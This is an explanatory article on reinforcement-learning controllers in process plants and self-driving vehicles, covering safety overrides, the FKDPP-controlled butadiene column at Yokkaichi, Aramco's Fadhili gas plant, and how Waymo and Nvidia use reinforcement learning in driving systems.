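# Safety overrides for reinforcement learning in process plants and self-driving vehicles

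## What are a learned controller and a safety override?

A controller is a program or device that adjusts a machine to keep a measured quantity, such as a temperature, a liquid level or a speed, near a chosen value. Engineers usually write the rule for those adjustments. In reinforcement learning, a program instead finds the rule by trying actions, receiving a numerical reward after each one, and changing its behaviour to collect more reward. A few chemical and gas plants now use controllers made this way, and such controllers also help plan how some robotaxis drive.

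A learned controller is any control system whose decision rule comes wholly or partly from training on recorded data or in a simulator. An override is any mechanism that blocks, changes or replaces such a controller's action for safety reasons. Both can be simple. A learned controller can run on a hobbyist's circuit board, and an override can be a float switch that cuts the power to a pump.

### Three ways to hold a water level

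In a simple example, a tank has an inlet valve at the top and an open drain at the bottom. A sensor measures the level, and a controller sets the valve anywhere from closed (0%) to fully open (100%) to keep the level at a target of 10 cm. The controller works by feedback, which means it compares the measured level with the target, moves the valve, and measures again. The difference between the target and the measured level is called the error. If someone opens the drain wider, the level falls, the error grows and the controller opens the valve further, even though it has no information about the drain.

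The standard feedback rule is PID control, short for proportional-integral-derivative. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, cite a survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals and paper, which put PID's share of regulatory controllers at 97%. The rule adds up three terms, for the present error *e*, its sum over time and its rate of change:

valve opening = Kp × *e* + Ki × (sum of *e* over time) + Kd × (rate of change of *e*)

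Suppose the level is 8 cm and rising by 0.1 cm a second. With Kp at 5% of valve opening per centimetre, the present error of 2 cm contributes 10%. With Ki at 0.05, the error added up since start-up, 800 centimetre-seconds, contributes 40%. The error is shrinking by 0.1 cm a second, so with Kd at 20 the last term subtracts 2%, and the controller sets the valve to 48% open.

A purely proportional controller would close the valve whenever the error reached zero, while the drain kept emptying the tank. The level therefore settles below the target, where the remaining error holds the valve open. In one of Åström and Murray's simulated examples, the shortfall is half of the requested change at a gain (Kp) of 1 and 17% at a gain of 5, but the system becomes unstable at a gain of 8. The middle term removes the shortfall without such a high gain by summing past errors.

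Model predictive control (MPC) uses a forecast instead of a fixed formula. The forecast requires a model. A simple one is enough for a tank, where the level rises at a rate equal to inflow minus outflow, divided by the tank's cross-sectional area. At each step, a computer searches for the sequence of valve positions over, say, the next minute that keeps the predicted level closest to 10 cm without passing a limit such as 16 cm. It applies only the first position, then measures the level and solves the problem again. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) summarizes this cycle as plan, act, measure and replan. If the model includes a rise in demand thirty seconds from now, the valve can start to open before the level changes.

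MPC can guarantee that limits hold, but only relative to its model (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025, *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*). The search can also fail, because from some levels no sequence of valve positions satisfies every limit. Practical versions therefore often penalise a breach instead of forbidding it.

A reinforcement-learning *policy* is a trained rule that turns sensor readings into an action, and it does no searching when it chooses that action. *Rollout Then Optimize* (2025) says that reinforcement learning does most of its computation before deployment and that the finished policy then runs very quickly. The *state* is the condition of the system, in this case the level and perhaps its recent history. The *action* is the valve position, and the *reward* is a number that scores the result. Training looks for the policy with the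 largest expected total reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, at most 1, sets how much later rewards count.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Intelligent Water Level Control* (2025) describes a real tank of this kind, built by a team based mainly in Cusco, Peru. Their policy controlled the speed of an inlet pump instead of the valve in the example above. It received the level, the error and the accumulated error as inputs. The reward was +10 when the level was within 0.1 cm of the target, −1 when it was not, and −100 if the level went above 16 cm or below zero.

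Training used two neural networks, an actor and a critic. The actor was the policy. The critic estimated the total future reward of taking a given action in a given state. The training program corrected that estimate toward the reward just received plus the critic's estimate for the next state, then shifted the actor toward actions with higher estimates. It also explored, adding random noise to the actor's output to try pump speeds the policy would not otherwise have produced. After 1,000 simulated runs of 200 steps each, the team copied only the actor to an Arduino Uno, a cheap microcontroller. The policy consists of only 21 numbers and takes an estimated millisecond or less to compute a pump speed.

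The −100 is a penalty that the controller can offset with other rewards, so it does not work as a safety limit. One step of overfilling scores 99 points less than merely missing the target, and reaching the target nine steps sooner makes up those 99 points. This trade-off hardly arises in a tank, because overfilling is a poor way to reach a target early, but the method does not rule it out elsewhere. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, point out that penalties do not guarantee strict compliance. They add that the usual constrained versions of reinforcement learning limit violations only on average, whereas process plants typically need limits to hold at every step. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, list the guarantees of model-free reinforcement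 learning, which the Cusco team used, as "none intrinsic", so any assurance has to come from something added to the policy.

A learned controller can move the valve directly or act through a conventional controller. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes policies that tune an existing PID loop, replace it, work together with MPC, or choose the targets that the loop holds. On the tank, a policy of the last kind would choose a target level of 10 cm or 12 cm, and the PID loop would move the valve. The policy's mistakes would affect the water only through the PID loop, so they would act more slowly and be easier to bound.

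### Why training happens in a simulator

A thousand runs of 200 one-second steps would take about 56 hours on the real tank, with the pump speed close to random in the early runs. On a 20 cm tank that is a nuisance. Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, discuss a policy for the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt, Germany. Each training run covered a week of operation, so a thousand would take nineteen years on the real network. Safety is a more serious objection than time. Bloor and colleagues describe exploration on a working process as potentially dangerous as well as expensive, and Lang (2023), in *Development of a Reinforcement Learning Agent for Advanced Process Control*, treats it as obvious that an unproven trial-and-error method cannot go straight onto an industrial plant.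 The danger is even clearer on a road, where a policy would have to crash to learn from collisions.

Developers therefore usually fit a simulator to measurements of the real equipment, train the policy there, freeze its parameters and install it. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) calls this the dominant way of putting reinforcement-learning controllers on hardware in robotics. Developers can also train the policy on recorded operating data instead of a simulator. One exception is *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Shallow Controllers* (2021), which reports training on a physical system. The policy was a PID controller, so learning could change only the controller's few settings.

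An advantage of keeping the policy fixed is that the policy engineers tested is the one that runs. However, a fixed policy does not adjust as equipment wears or when someone installs a new boiler. Lademann and colleagues warn that such changes may require revising the simulator and training the policy again.

A policy trained in simulation also learns from the simulator's errors. The Cusco controller changed the pump speed smoothly in simulation, but on the real tank its command swung abruptly between distant values, even when the level was steady. The team suspects that the policy was overreacting to sensor noise. Their figures suggest that the reward contributed, because it made a distinction at 0.1 cm while the sensor was accurate only to about 0.3 cm. The policy had therefore learned to correct errors smaller than the sensor could reliably measure. *Heavy Metal Acrobatics* (2026) reports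 similar evidence from a skid-steer loader (a small construction vehicle), on which policies trained without simulated sensor noise did not perform reliably. The developers added noise, random variations in the loader's physical properties and random shoves during training.

Such measures narrow the gap between simulation and the real equipment but don't close it. Over 90 simulated days, the Darmstadt policy had operating costs of 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 8.8 for the factory's rule-based controller. Over three days on the real network, the policy cost more than the rule-based controller (8.6 cents against 8.3) and had a larger shortfall in supply temperature (3.5 °C against 1.1 °C). Three days with differing starting conditions are weak evidence of the gap's size, but they show that a good score in a calibrated simulator doesn't guarantee good performance on the equipment.

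### Four ways to overrule a policy

A learned controller on the tank's inlet valve could suddenly raise its output from 48% to 100% when the level is already at 13 cm.

The mildest response is to limit the action. A few lines of code between the policy and the valve can cap the opening, or cap how far it may change in one cycle, which is one of the remedies the Cusco team proposes for its jumping pump. With a cap of 5 percentage points every four seconds, the valve needs about 40 seconds to open fully. The weakness is that the learned controller stays in charge throughout. The tank can overflow even if every step stays within the cap, because the cap ignores the tank's level. A safety filter is a more elaborate limit that checks where each proposed action could lead and replaces any that could end in an unsafe state.

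A fallback switches control from the policy to another controller. In the Darmstadt network, a rule-based controller takes over if the temperature in the middle of the buffer store leaves the range of 45 to 85 °C during production, and the policy resumes once the temperature is back in range. On the tank, a PID controller might take over when the level rises above 14 cm. The threshold must be low enough to leave the fallback room to recover. If the level is already at 15.9 cm and the valve takes several seconds to close, no controller can keep it under 16 cm.

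Switching controllers can also cause problems. While the policy controls the valve, an idle PID controller may keep summing an error it cannot correct and then start with a very wrong output. Åström and Murray describe how engineers handle this when switching between manual and automatic control. They make the idle controller's output follow the actual valve position until it takes over.

A handover passes control, or a single decision, to a person. For example, an alarm sounds, and an operator switches the controller from automatic to manual and sets the valve to 20%. This works only if someone is present, notices the alarm, understands the situation and has time to act. But a person can use information that no sensor supplies. An operator who looks into the tank and finds it half empty knows that the level reading is false, while every automatic controller using that sensor would have acted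 on it.

Shutdown means no longer trying to hold the level. A float switch at 16 cm cuts power to the inlet valve, a spring closes the valve, and the tank drains. The switch doesn't depend on the policy, the level sensor or the control computer, so it still works if any of them fails. Process plants apply the same idea on a larger scale in safety instrumented systems, which have their own sensors, logic and valves. Shutdown loses production, and someone has to decide beforehand which state is safe. If the tank supplies cooling water to a hot reactor, closing the inlet is dangerous, and the spring should push the valve open.

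### Stopping a plant and stopping a vehicle

Process plants and self-driving vehicles look much alike in the mathematics of control, but they differ when something has to overrule the controller. Åström and Murray put the level in a tank and the speed of a car in the same class of simple systems, and they use a PID-type rule for cruise control.

A plant stays in one place, and its designers can usually work out in advance which valves to open or close and which pumps to stop to bring it to a state in which it can remain. Operators sit in a control room at the distributed control system (DCS), the computers that run the ordinary control loops and display the plant's condition. Many processes are also slow. The Darmstadt policy, for example, acts once every three minutes. A shutdown may still be costly, and some chemical reactions keep giving off heat after the feed stops, but the staff know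 beforehand what state they are trying to reach.

A moving vehicle has no such safe state ready. At 100 km/h it covers 28 metres every second, and braking at a moderate 4 metres per second squared takes about seven seconds and nearly 100 metres. A car that stops in a motorway lane endangers the traffic behind it, so the safe place may be a hard shoulder or a side street, depending on where the vehicle is. The vehicle needs sensors, steering and planning software to get there, and a fault in one of these may be what prompted the stop. Engineers call the stable stopped state at the end of this manoeuvre a minimal risk condition. A driverless car also has no operator on board. Remote assistance staff can respond to its queries or suggest a path, but they do not steer it continuously, and seven seconds gives them little time to understand a scene they were not watching.

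## Which industrial plants does reinforcement learning control?

Very few industrial plants are publicly known to be controlled by reinforcement learning. The best documented case is a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, where a reinforcement-learning policy has been setting two valves since 2022. Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, has since deployed several such policies at its Fadhili gas plant. Both sites use an algorithm from Yokogawa Electric, a Japanese maker of plant control systems. Many other examples of "AI control" involve a different kind of learning, a short trial, or a program that only gives advice.

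The software's degree of authority matters more than its label. In Hydrocarbon Processing's *Online Exclusive Technical Q&A* (2022), Hiroaki Kanokogi, one of the algorithm's inventors, distinguishes software that sets a valve's position, software that enters the target for an existing control loop, and software that suggests a target to an operator. An operator can ignore a bad suggestion, whereas a bad valve position affects the process directly.

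### The butadiene column at Yokkaichi

The column belongs to ENEOS Materials, which was the rubber business of the chemical company JSR until April 2022. It purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Distillation separates liquids by heating a mixture until the component with the lower boiling point rises as vapour. Butadiene boils at nearly the same temperature as the substance it must be separated from, so changes in the heat supply or in the level of liquid in the column can spoil the product. The plant heats the column partly with waste heat and partly with steam, which costs money. Rain or snow can disrupt the process by suddenly cooling the surroundings.

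Much of the plant already ran automatically, but operators still adjusted two valves on this column about every 15 minutes to hold the level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall trying and failing to automate the job with both the DCS and advanced process control, the industry's term for model-based methods that choose targets for PID loops.

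Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, explained the choice of column at a Yokogawa conference in 2026. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, his team looked for a process that still needed frequent operator actions, had useful data and offered a real gain in stability, quality or energy use. It did not want to replace PID or advanced control where they already worked well. The choice probably also made the experiment safer, because operators who can run a column by acting four times an hour have a fair chance of taking over if the policy performs badly.

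The project began in August 2020 with a subsidy from Japan's industry ministry. According to Yokogawa (2022), engineers built a simulator of the column from its design information and trained the policy in it. They then checked the policy against live readings and past operating data, including data from periods when problems had occurred. Veteran operators judged whether its instructions made sense. Sakura adds that engineers trained the policy further if they found its behaviour hard to explain or its energy benefit unclear.

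For the next six months, the policy only proposed valve settings, and operators typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. A Japanese government record, the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes' *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), describes the same arrangement, in which the software kept its output within the equipment's safe operating range and an operator decided whether to use it. This stage gave operators time to learn how the policy behaved, but it was an easier test than full control because they screened out the suggestions they disliked. Neither company's account gives the number of rejected suggestions, which would show how much this screening mattered.

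The policy then controlled the column continuously for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Sakura reports that nobody took over manually and that all products met their specifications. Yokogawa made a slightly looser claim at the time, announcing that "basically, no human intervention was required".

One member of the plant's staff remembers operators phoning several times during the run to ask whether they could stop the AI. It was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The operators could switch it off, so the run was unbroken both because the policy performed well and because they chose to leave it on. The staff now say they are comfortable with it, and they have learned new ways of using the valves by watching it.

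The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown and ran for most of a year, during which the outdoor temperature varied by about 40 °C with the seasons. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system in March 2023. The policy holds the level within 5% of its target, and the staff would like to get it within about 2%.

Yokogawa's accounts differ on whether the policy stayed the same over that year. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the same model remained in use after the plant was modified during a shutdown, and Takamitsu Matsubara, the professor whose group helped develop the algorithm, took this as a sign of robustness. In a later customer account, Yokogawa described a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after a shutdown, and used data from the first run. The two accounts may refer to different shutdowns. If they refer to the same one, the engineers who revised the model deserve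 some of the credit for the robustness.

The most quoted result is a 40% cut in steam use and the related carbon dioxide emissions, compared with manual control. A footnote to the 2023 announcement gives the baseline as the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the figure does not describe the whole plant. *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the column's steam consumption. In both accounts, the comparison is with people who adjusted two valves every 15 minutes. An automatic controller without reinforcement learning might have achieved some of the saving by adjusting both valves together and more often, and nothing published separates that share from the part due to reinforcement learning.

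By the time Sakura spoke in 2026, the policy had been in routine use for more than four years, through regular shutdowns, and he reported no model-related problems.

Sakura said the AI model "was never the only safety barrier." Fixed rules limit the policy's outputs. The plant's original DCS alarms and interlocks remain active. Interlocks are fixed logic that forces equipment into a set state when a measured value crosses a limit. The plant also has separate safety instrumentation. Operators can stop the policy and return to ordinary DCS operation. Before the 2022 run, the companies also planned what staff should do if the AI system malfunctioned.

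### How the algorithm learns from few trials

Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP) grew out of robotics. Its predecessor, Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming, appears in Cui's (2017) doctoral thesis at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, *Practical Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Complex Robot Systems with High Dimensional States*. Cui needed a method for a robot hand driven by air-powered artificial muscles, on which every trial took time. Yokogawa and the institute presented FKDPP, the version for plants, in 2018.

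*Dynamic policy programming* keeps learning steady by penalising large changes between the old policy and the new one. It measures the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ. Many other reinforcement-learning methods estimate the value of each action and then switch to whichever looks best. With little data the estimates are poor, so the policy can move into situations it has never sampled, where its estimates are even worse.

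In practice the program keeps a number Ψ(s, a), called a preference, for taking action *a* in state *s*. During training it picks actions at random but favours those with higher preferences. After a batch of trials it computes a new target for each preference:

new Ψ(s, a) = old Ψ(s, a) + r + γM(s′) − M(s)

The reward is *r*, the next state is *s′*, and γ is the discount factor. M(s) is an average of the preferences for all the actions available in state *s*, weighted towards the highest. An action therefore gains preference when its reward and the state it leads to are better than is normally expected from the current state. Because the old preference stays in the sum, a misleading sample changes the policy slightly without erasing what was learned in earlier trials. The setting η controls the strength of the penalty. When Cui made η very small, learning slowed down, and when it was too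 large, the penalty became too weak and learning could diverge.

The *kernel* deals with the number of possible states. A level or a temperature can take any value, so the program cannot keep a separate preference for each one. A common remedy covers the range of states with a grid of overlapping functions, but the grid grows explosively. For a simulated robot arm with five joints, nine functions per joint and 21 possible actions, Cui counted 1,240,029 functions. A kernel k(x, x′) is a formula that scores how similar two situations are, where each situation *x* combines a state and an action. The program stores a limited set of situations it has met and computes the preference for a new one from its resemblance to them:

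Ψ(x) = α₁k(x₁, x) + α₂k(x₂, x) + … + αₙk(xₙ, x)

The program learns by adjusting the weights α. It stores a new situation only if those already stored represent it badly. On the five-joint arm, fewer than 200 stored situations were enough. The program also needs fewer trials because it applies what it learns in one situation to similar ones. On a water tank, for example, it treats levels of 8.0 cm and 8.1 cm as nearly the same situation, so what it learns at one carries over to the other. It also reuses the data from all its earlier trials at every update.

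Cui's tests suggest that the kernel would not have been enough without the penalty on large changes. With 40 joints, Cui's method succeeded in 77% of attempts, while two other methods that used kernels but lacked the penalty succeeded in 22% and 2%.

The *factorial* part concerns actions. If each of 20 joints has five possible moves, there are about 95 trillion combinations to compare at every step. Cui avoided this problem in simulation by letting only one joint move at a time, but a chemical plant can't always do that with its valves. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) instead splits the set of actions into factors. Ten valves with five options each have almost ten million combinations of settings but only 50 individual settings. Zhu and colleagues tested a successor to FKDPP on a commercial simulator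 of a plant making vinyl acetate, an ingredient of plastics and glues. The policy produced more vinyl acetate and performed comparably to a state-of-the-art model-based controller.

The factorial part can't have saved much at Yokkaichi, because there are only two valves. With five options for each valve, it would reduce 25 combinations to ten options. The system more likely learned quickly there because of the other features and the engineers' existing knowledge. Kanokogi attributes much of the reduction in trials to Yokogawa's knowledge of plant control, and Matsubara calls the reward design the key to the method.

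Yokogawa often cites "around 30 learning trials". *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control* (Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara, 2020) gives the clearest picture of what a trial involves. It describes an experiment that used Cui's version of the algorithm on three stacked water tanks. A valve feeds the top tank, and the controller has to hold the level in the bottom one at 30%. Water takes time to reach the bottom tank, so the controller has to act well before it sees the result. Every two seconds the policy could leave the valve alone or change its opening by 1 or 3 percentage points in either direction. A trial was 200 such steps, so 30 trials gave the program 6,000 decisions to learn from. Training on the real tanks took about four hours.

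The trained policy brought the bottom tank to a stable level in 82 seconds. A PID controller overshot and took 208 seconds, but the team had tuned it with a 1942 method that engineers know is prone to overshoot, so more careful tuning might have narrowed the gap. Once the level had settled, the PID controller kept it closer to the target, with an average of 29.96% against 31.36% for the policy.

The experiment's success also depended on a small design choice. The water level never settled reliably when the policy received one set of six readings per step. The policy worked when the team supplied four sets, half a second apart, probably because a series of readings shows which way the water is moving.

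Thirty trials is the length of one training run, and engineers may need several runs to find good settings for quantities such as η. *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control* (Zhu, Takami and colleagues, 2022), from the same research group, addresses this problem. Quick learning helps a plant operator less than it might seem, because the trials take place in a simulator and most of a project's time goes to other work. The Yokkaichi project took 18 months from its start to the end of the 35-day run. In Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), Karthik Gopalakrishnan, a consultant at Yokogawa, says a deployment typically takes one to two years, largely because of testing and validation.

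### Aramco's gas plant at Fadhili

In October 2025 Yokogawa announced a larger installation at Fadhili in Saudi Arabia. Raw natural gas often contains hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide, known as "acid gases". A plant removes them by washing the gas with a solution of amines, chemicals that bind to them. Steam then heats the solution to drive off the acid gases so that the plant can reuse the amines. Circulating too much solution wastes steam and power, while circulating too little leaves acid gas in the product.

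Several FKDPP agents, each a separate learned controller, together control the core of the acid gas removal unit. According to Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* (2025), Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator of the plant, assessed their reliability and connected them to the plant's DCS so that its existing safety functions still applied. The agents were introduced in three phases, each covering more of the process.

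In the first results, amine and steam use fell by 10 to 15% and electricity use by about 5%. According to Hydrocarbon Engineering, Yokogawa also reported a more stable process and a "significant decrease" in manual intervention by operators, but gave no figure for the decrease. The two companies were still evaluating the system in detail when they published these results, so the figures are preliminary, and they come from an interested party.

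At Fadhili, several agents act on connected equipment, so each one changes the conditions the others face. This difficulty doesn't arise when a single policy controls a single column. One agent might cut the flow of amine while another, reacting to the result, increases the steam. Yokogawa describes its agents as coordinated, though Gopalakrishnan says both that they complement each other and that they work independently. The announcement doesn't explain how the agents coordinate. It also describes the control as "direct" without specifying whether the agents position the valves themselves, as at Yokkaichi, or set targets for the control loops that do.

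### Other plants and buildings

There is much less evidence for sites other than these two. Yokogawa uses FKDPP in one of its own semiconductor factories to save energy on heaters and coolers. Hiroshi Tanoguchi, a vice president of the company, describes this in Hydrocarbon Processing's *Digital Feature* (2023) as control "in reality", but he gives no figure for the savings and does not explain what the policy adjusts. Google's data centres are the better-known case of learned software controlling cooling. The policy on the Darmstadt factory's heating network also ran on real equipment, but only for three days and as research.

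Gopalakrishnan reports a proof of concept at a Japanese craft brewery, where FKDPP cut fermentation from 336 hours to 240. The brewer had difficulty managing temperature and time, but Gopalakrishnan does not specify whether the software changed the temperature itself or told someone what to set. Either way, a proof of concept falls short of routine operation.

Nian's University of Alberta thesis reports significant cost savings from machine learning and reinforcement learning at wastewater plants and on pipelines. It reports the two methods together, so the savings can't all be attributed to reinforcement learning. Software can also save money by advising operators instead of controlling equipment. The thesis does not establish that a reinforcement-learning policy runs any wastewater plant day to day.

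Refineries are an obvious target for vendors, but published examples are harder to find. Donepudi and colleagues, who work for Yokogawa and its subsidiary KBC, conclude in an article for refiners that FKDPP has shown its worth in "operational refinery environments". But their case study is the butadiene column at the Yokkaichi chemical plant.

Another Japanese project is easy to confuse with that one. ENEOS Corporation, the oil company in the same group, worked with the software firm Preferred Networks on a system that sends its output straight to the plant, with no operator approving each step. The 2021 government record lists its method as supervised learning, so the project is not evidence for or against reinforcement learning. The software learns from past data to predict quantities such as flow rates and product properties. It must also signal when the plant has moved outside the conditions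 it trained on, a requirement worth copying.

There may be installations that nobody has announced. Since February 2023, Yokogawa has sold FKDPP as a service for edge controllers, small industrial computers that sit close to the equipment (Yokogawa, 2023). A factory that installs such a controller on a furnace has no particular reason to tell anyone. Tanoguchi says that customers without AI expertise can build a control model themselves, and that the controller can act as often as every hundredth of a second. For these simpler uses, the customer has to make sure the result is safe.

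### What the owners and vendors leave out

Nearly everything known about Yokkaichi and Fadhili comes from companies with a stake in the outcome. Yokogawa co-developed the algorithm and supplies the control system at both plants. One of its subsidiaries made the simulator for Yokkaichi. Yokogawa also sponsored the *Control Global* report on Sakura's talk. It based its claim that the 2022 run was a world first on its own survey. For the same claim about the formal adoption in 2023, it relied on a search of public sources by the market researcher IoT Analytics, which would miss any use that hadn't been publicized.

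The results could still be true. ENEOS Materials has kept the system running for years at its own risk, which is better evidence than a press release. Sakura's account also describes procedure more specifically than advertising usually does. But the companies have published the savings and uptime figures a customer would want, and an engineer needs different numbers to judge safety.

The most useful missing figure is a count of how often the fixed limits restricted the policy's output. If that almost never happens, the policy is behaving well by itself, but if it happens every day, the limits account for much of the clean record, and the policy could cause problems on another column with looser limits. The published record doesn't include this count. It also doesn't report how often operators have switched the policy off since February 2022, their reasons, or any near misses in which an alarm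 or an interlock had to intervene. Sakura's phrase "model-related problems" may not cover trouble that began with a faulty sensor or a sticking valve, and another plant would want to know how the policy responds to a bad reading.

The hours in service are also missing. A system can be in routine use for four years and still be switched off during start-ups, shutdowns and difficult weeks. Switching it off then would be sensible, and operators do the same with conventional controllers, but the four years would mostly cover conditions in which the policy was expected to do well.

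## What part does reinforcement learning play in a self-driving vehicle?

In a self-driving vehicle, reinforcement learning usually comes later in training than it did at Yokkaichi, where the policy learned its task that way from the start. A large neural network first learns to copy human drivers, and reinforcement learning then adjusts it. That network is only one part of a chain that runs from the cameras to the wheels, and an error can begin in any part.

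### From the sensors to the steering

A self-driving vehicle first has to perceive its surroundings. Waymo, which started in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, fits its robotaxis with cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes one network that combines these readings over time into a description of the objects around the car, and a slower one that connects images with language to interpret unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane is clear, the slower network can signal that the car should take another route.

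Another network then predicts what other road users will do and proposes a trajectory, which is a path with a time attached to each point. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model from the chipmaker Nvidia that plans 64 points a tenth of a second apart, each determined by an acceleration and a curvature. The model takes 99 milliseconds to produce a plan, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres.

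Waymo's cars then pass the trajectory through a separate validation layer, which can reject it. Finally, a controller turns the accepted trajectory into steering, throttle and braking. In Nvidia's simulations, this controller uses model predictive control. The tank example has a similar arrangement, in which the policy chooses a target level and a PID loop controls the valve.

Some developers merge most of these steps into one "end-to-end" network that takes in sensor data and outputs a trajectory or even steering commands. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* places Tesla, Wayve and Waabi in this group. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Waymo has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and its own design is closer to these systems than the argument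 suggests. Waymo also trains its networks jointly from end to end, but keeps readable intermediate outputs, such as objects and road layout, that other software can check.

### Where imitation falls short

Imitation learning needs only recordings of people driving. Each recorded moment supplies an observation *o*, such as the camera images, and the expert's action or path *y*. Training changes the policy π to make this quantity as small as possible:

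average over all recorded moments of L(*y*, π(*o*))

L measures the gap between the expert's action and the policy's proposed action. The policy never moves the car during this training, so the next image shows where the human driver went, however bad the proposal was. Engineers call this open-loop training. On the road, the policy runs in a closed loop because each of its actions changes what the cameras record next.

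Small errors can then accumulate. Suppose a car travelling at 54 km/h points half a degree away from the direction of its lane. It drifts sideways by about 13 cm a second, and with 80 cm to spare it leaves the lane in roughly six seconds unless the policy corrects it. Human drivers seldom drift that far, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover, and even fewer crashes.

The measure L also misses much of what makes driving good. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that two trajectories can be equally close to the human's path even if one is smooth and the other brakes hard for no reason. *V-Max* (2025) adds the problem of causal confusion, in which a policy learns to rely on a cue that merely accompanies the right action. For example, it might learn to stay still because the car was still a moment ago, and then fail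 to move off when the light turns green.

*Lao Siji* (2026) gives some idea of how much the missing recoveries matter. Its developers adapted the driving model of openpilot, a driver-assistance system, for a competition in a simulator built from real road scenes. Before closed-loop training, failures of sideways position outnumbered frontal collisions by 2.5 to 3.8 times. Most of the later gain came from examples of the car correcting its own sideways errors. Without them, the model did little better than it had after offline training.

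A policy can practice recovering without rewards. A developer can let it drive in a simulator, have a stronger "teacher" program supply the right action for each situation the policy gets into, and train the policy on those actions. An improvement from closed-loop training therefore may not come from reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning begins when the policy tries out behaviours and receives a score for each. Yang and colleagues express the usual goal in a form equivalent to making this quantity as large as possible:

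expected reward − λ × (distance from a reference policy)

The first term can count collisions, progress, comfort and traffic rules, so a crash lowers the score even if no human driver in the recordings ever crashed. The second term penalizes change, as in Yokogawa's algorithm, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The reference is typically the version trained by imitation, so the penalty protects the skills already learned and limits the damage from a badly designed reward. Driving rewards are hard to design well. Yang and colleagues note that fixed rules often fail to capture whether a lane change is natural or whether a car gives way at the right moment, so some developers train a second network to judge these qualities.

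Training a driving system from the start with reinforcement learning alone is difficult. According to *V-Max*, rewards provide too weak a training signal for the large networks that perception needs, and simulators that are both fast and realistic are hard to build. But not every part of the task requires imitation. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* describes a policy that learned by driving among copies of itself, without any human driving data, and outperformed earlier specialised systems on three simulation benchmarks. Those benchmarks test decisions in simulated traffic, which is easier than driving on a real street from raw camera images.

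### Waymo's driver, simulator and critic

Waymo builds three systems on one base network, which it calls the Waymo Foundation Model. The Driver plans the car's movements. The Simulator generates scenes and the behaviour of other traffic, and the Critic evaluates how well the Driver did.

Reinforcement learning takes place in what Waymo calls the inner loop, where the Driver practises in the Simulator and the simulated traffic responds to its actions. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* describes this closed-loop simulation as essential for reinforcement learning. In a replayed recording, the other cars do not react to the Driver, so it could cut in front of one without learning that the car would have to brake.

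The Simulator can also supply events that a fleet would rarely meet. Waymo (2026) shows simulated encounters with an elephant, a lion and a car-sized tumbleweed. Engineers can also take a situation in which the car gave way and simulate what would have happened if it had gone ahead, which is more useful for ordinary driving.

In the outer loop, the Critic searches logs from real roads for poor behaviour, and Waymo generates better alternatives as new training data. Waymo then tests the revised Driver in the Simulator and releases it only after a safety review, so real driving improves the policy mainly between software releases. Training on corrected examples seems closer to imitation than to trial and error, and Waymo applies the term reinforcement learning only to the inner loop.

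The full-size models are too large to run in a car, so Waymo uses them as teachers to train smaller "student" models that run in the car and reproduce their behaviour, a process called distillation. Waymo does not specify whether it uses reinforcement learning to train the teacher, the student or both, so the network in the car may have been trained on rewards directly or may only have copied a network that was.

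Waymo says that a separate Critic keeps the Driver from "grading its own homework", but the separation is incomplete because the Driver, Simulator and Critic all derive from the same foundation model. If that model represents some kind of road user badly, the Driver could respond wrongly to that road user, the Simulator could portray it inaccurately and the Critic could miss the error. Road data and human reviewers offer some protection against this.

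It is also hard for outsiders to judge how realistic the simulation is. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reports doubts about this and two companies' responses. Waabi gives its simulator a realism score of 99.7%, based on paired tests of how the same software drives in simulation and on the road. Waymo cites internal benchmarks, but it has not published its reward or a comparison of the Driver with and without the inner loop.

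### What other developers disclose

Nvidia gives far more detail than Waymo, but its paper describes road tests rather than a driverless service. Alpamayo-R1 first learned from recorded driving and written explanations of driving decisions. During reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers to the same recorded scene, each with an explanation and a planned trajectory. The training program scores each answer and subtracts the group's average score. Answers that score above the average count for more in the next update.

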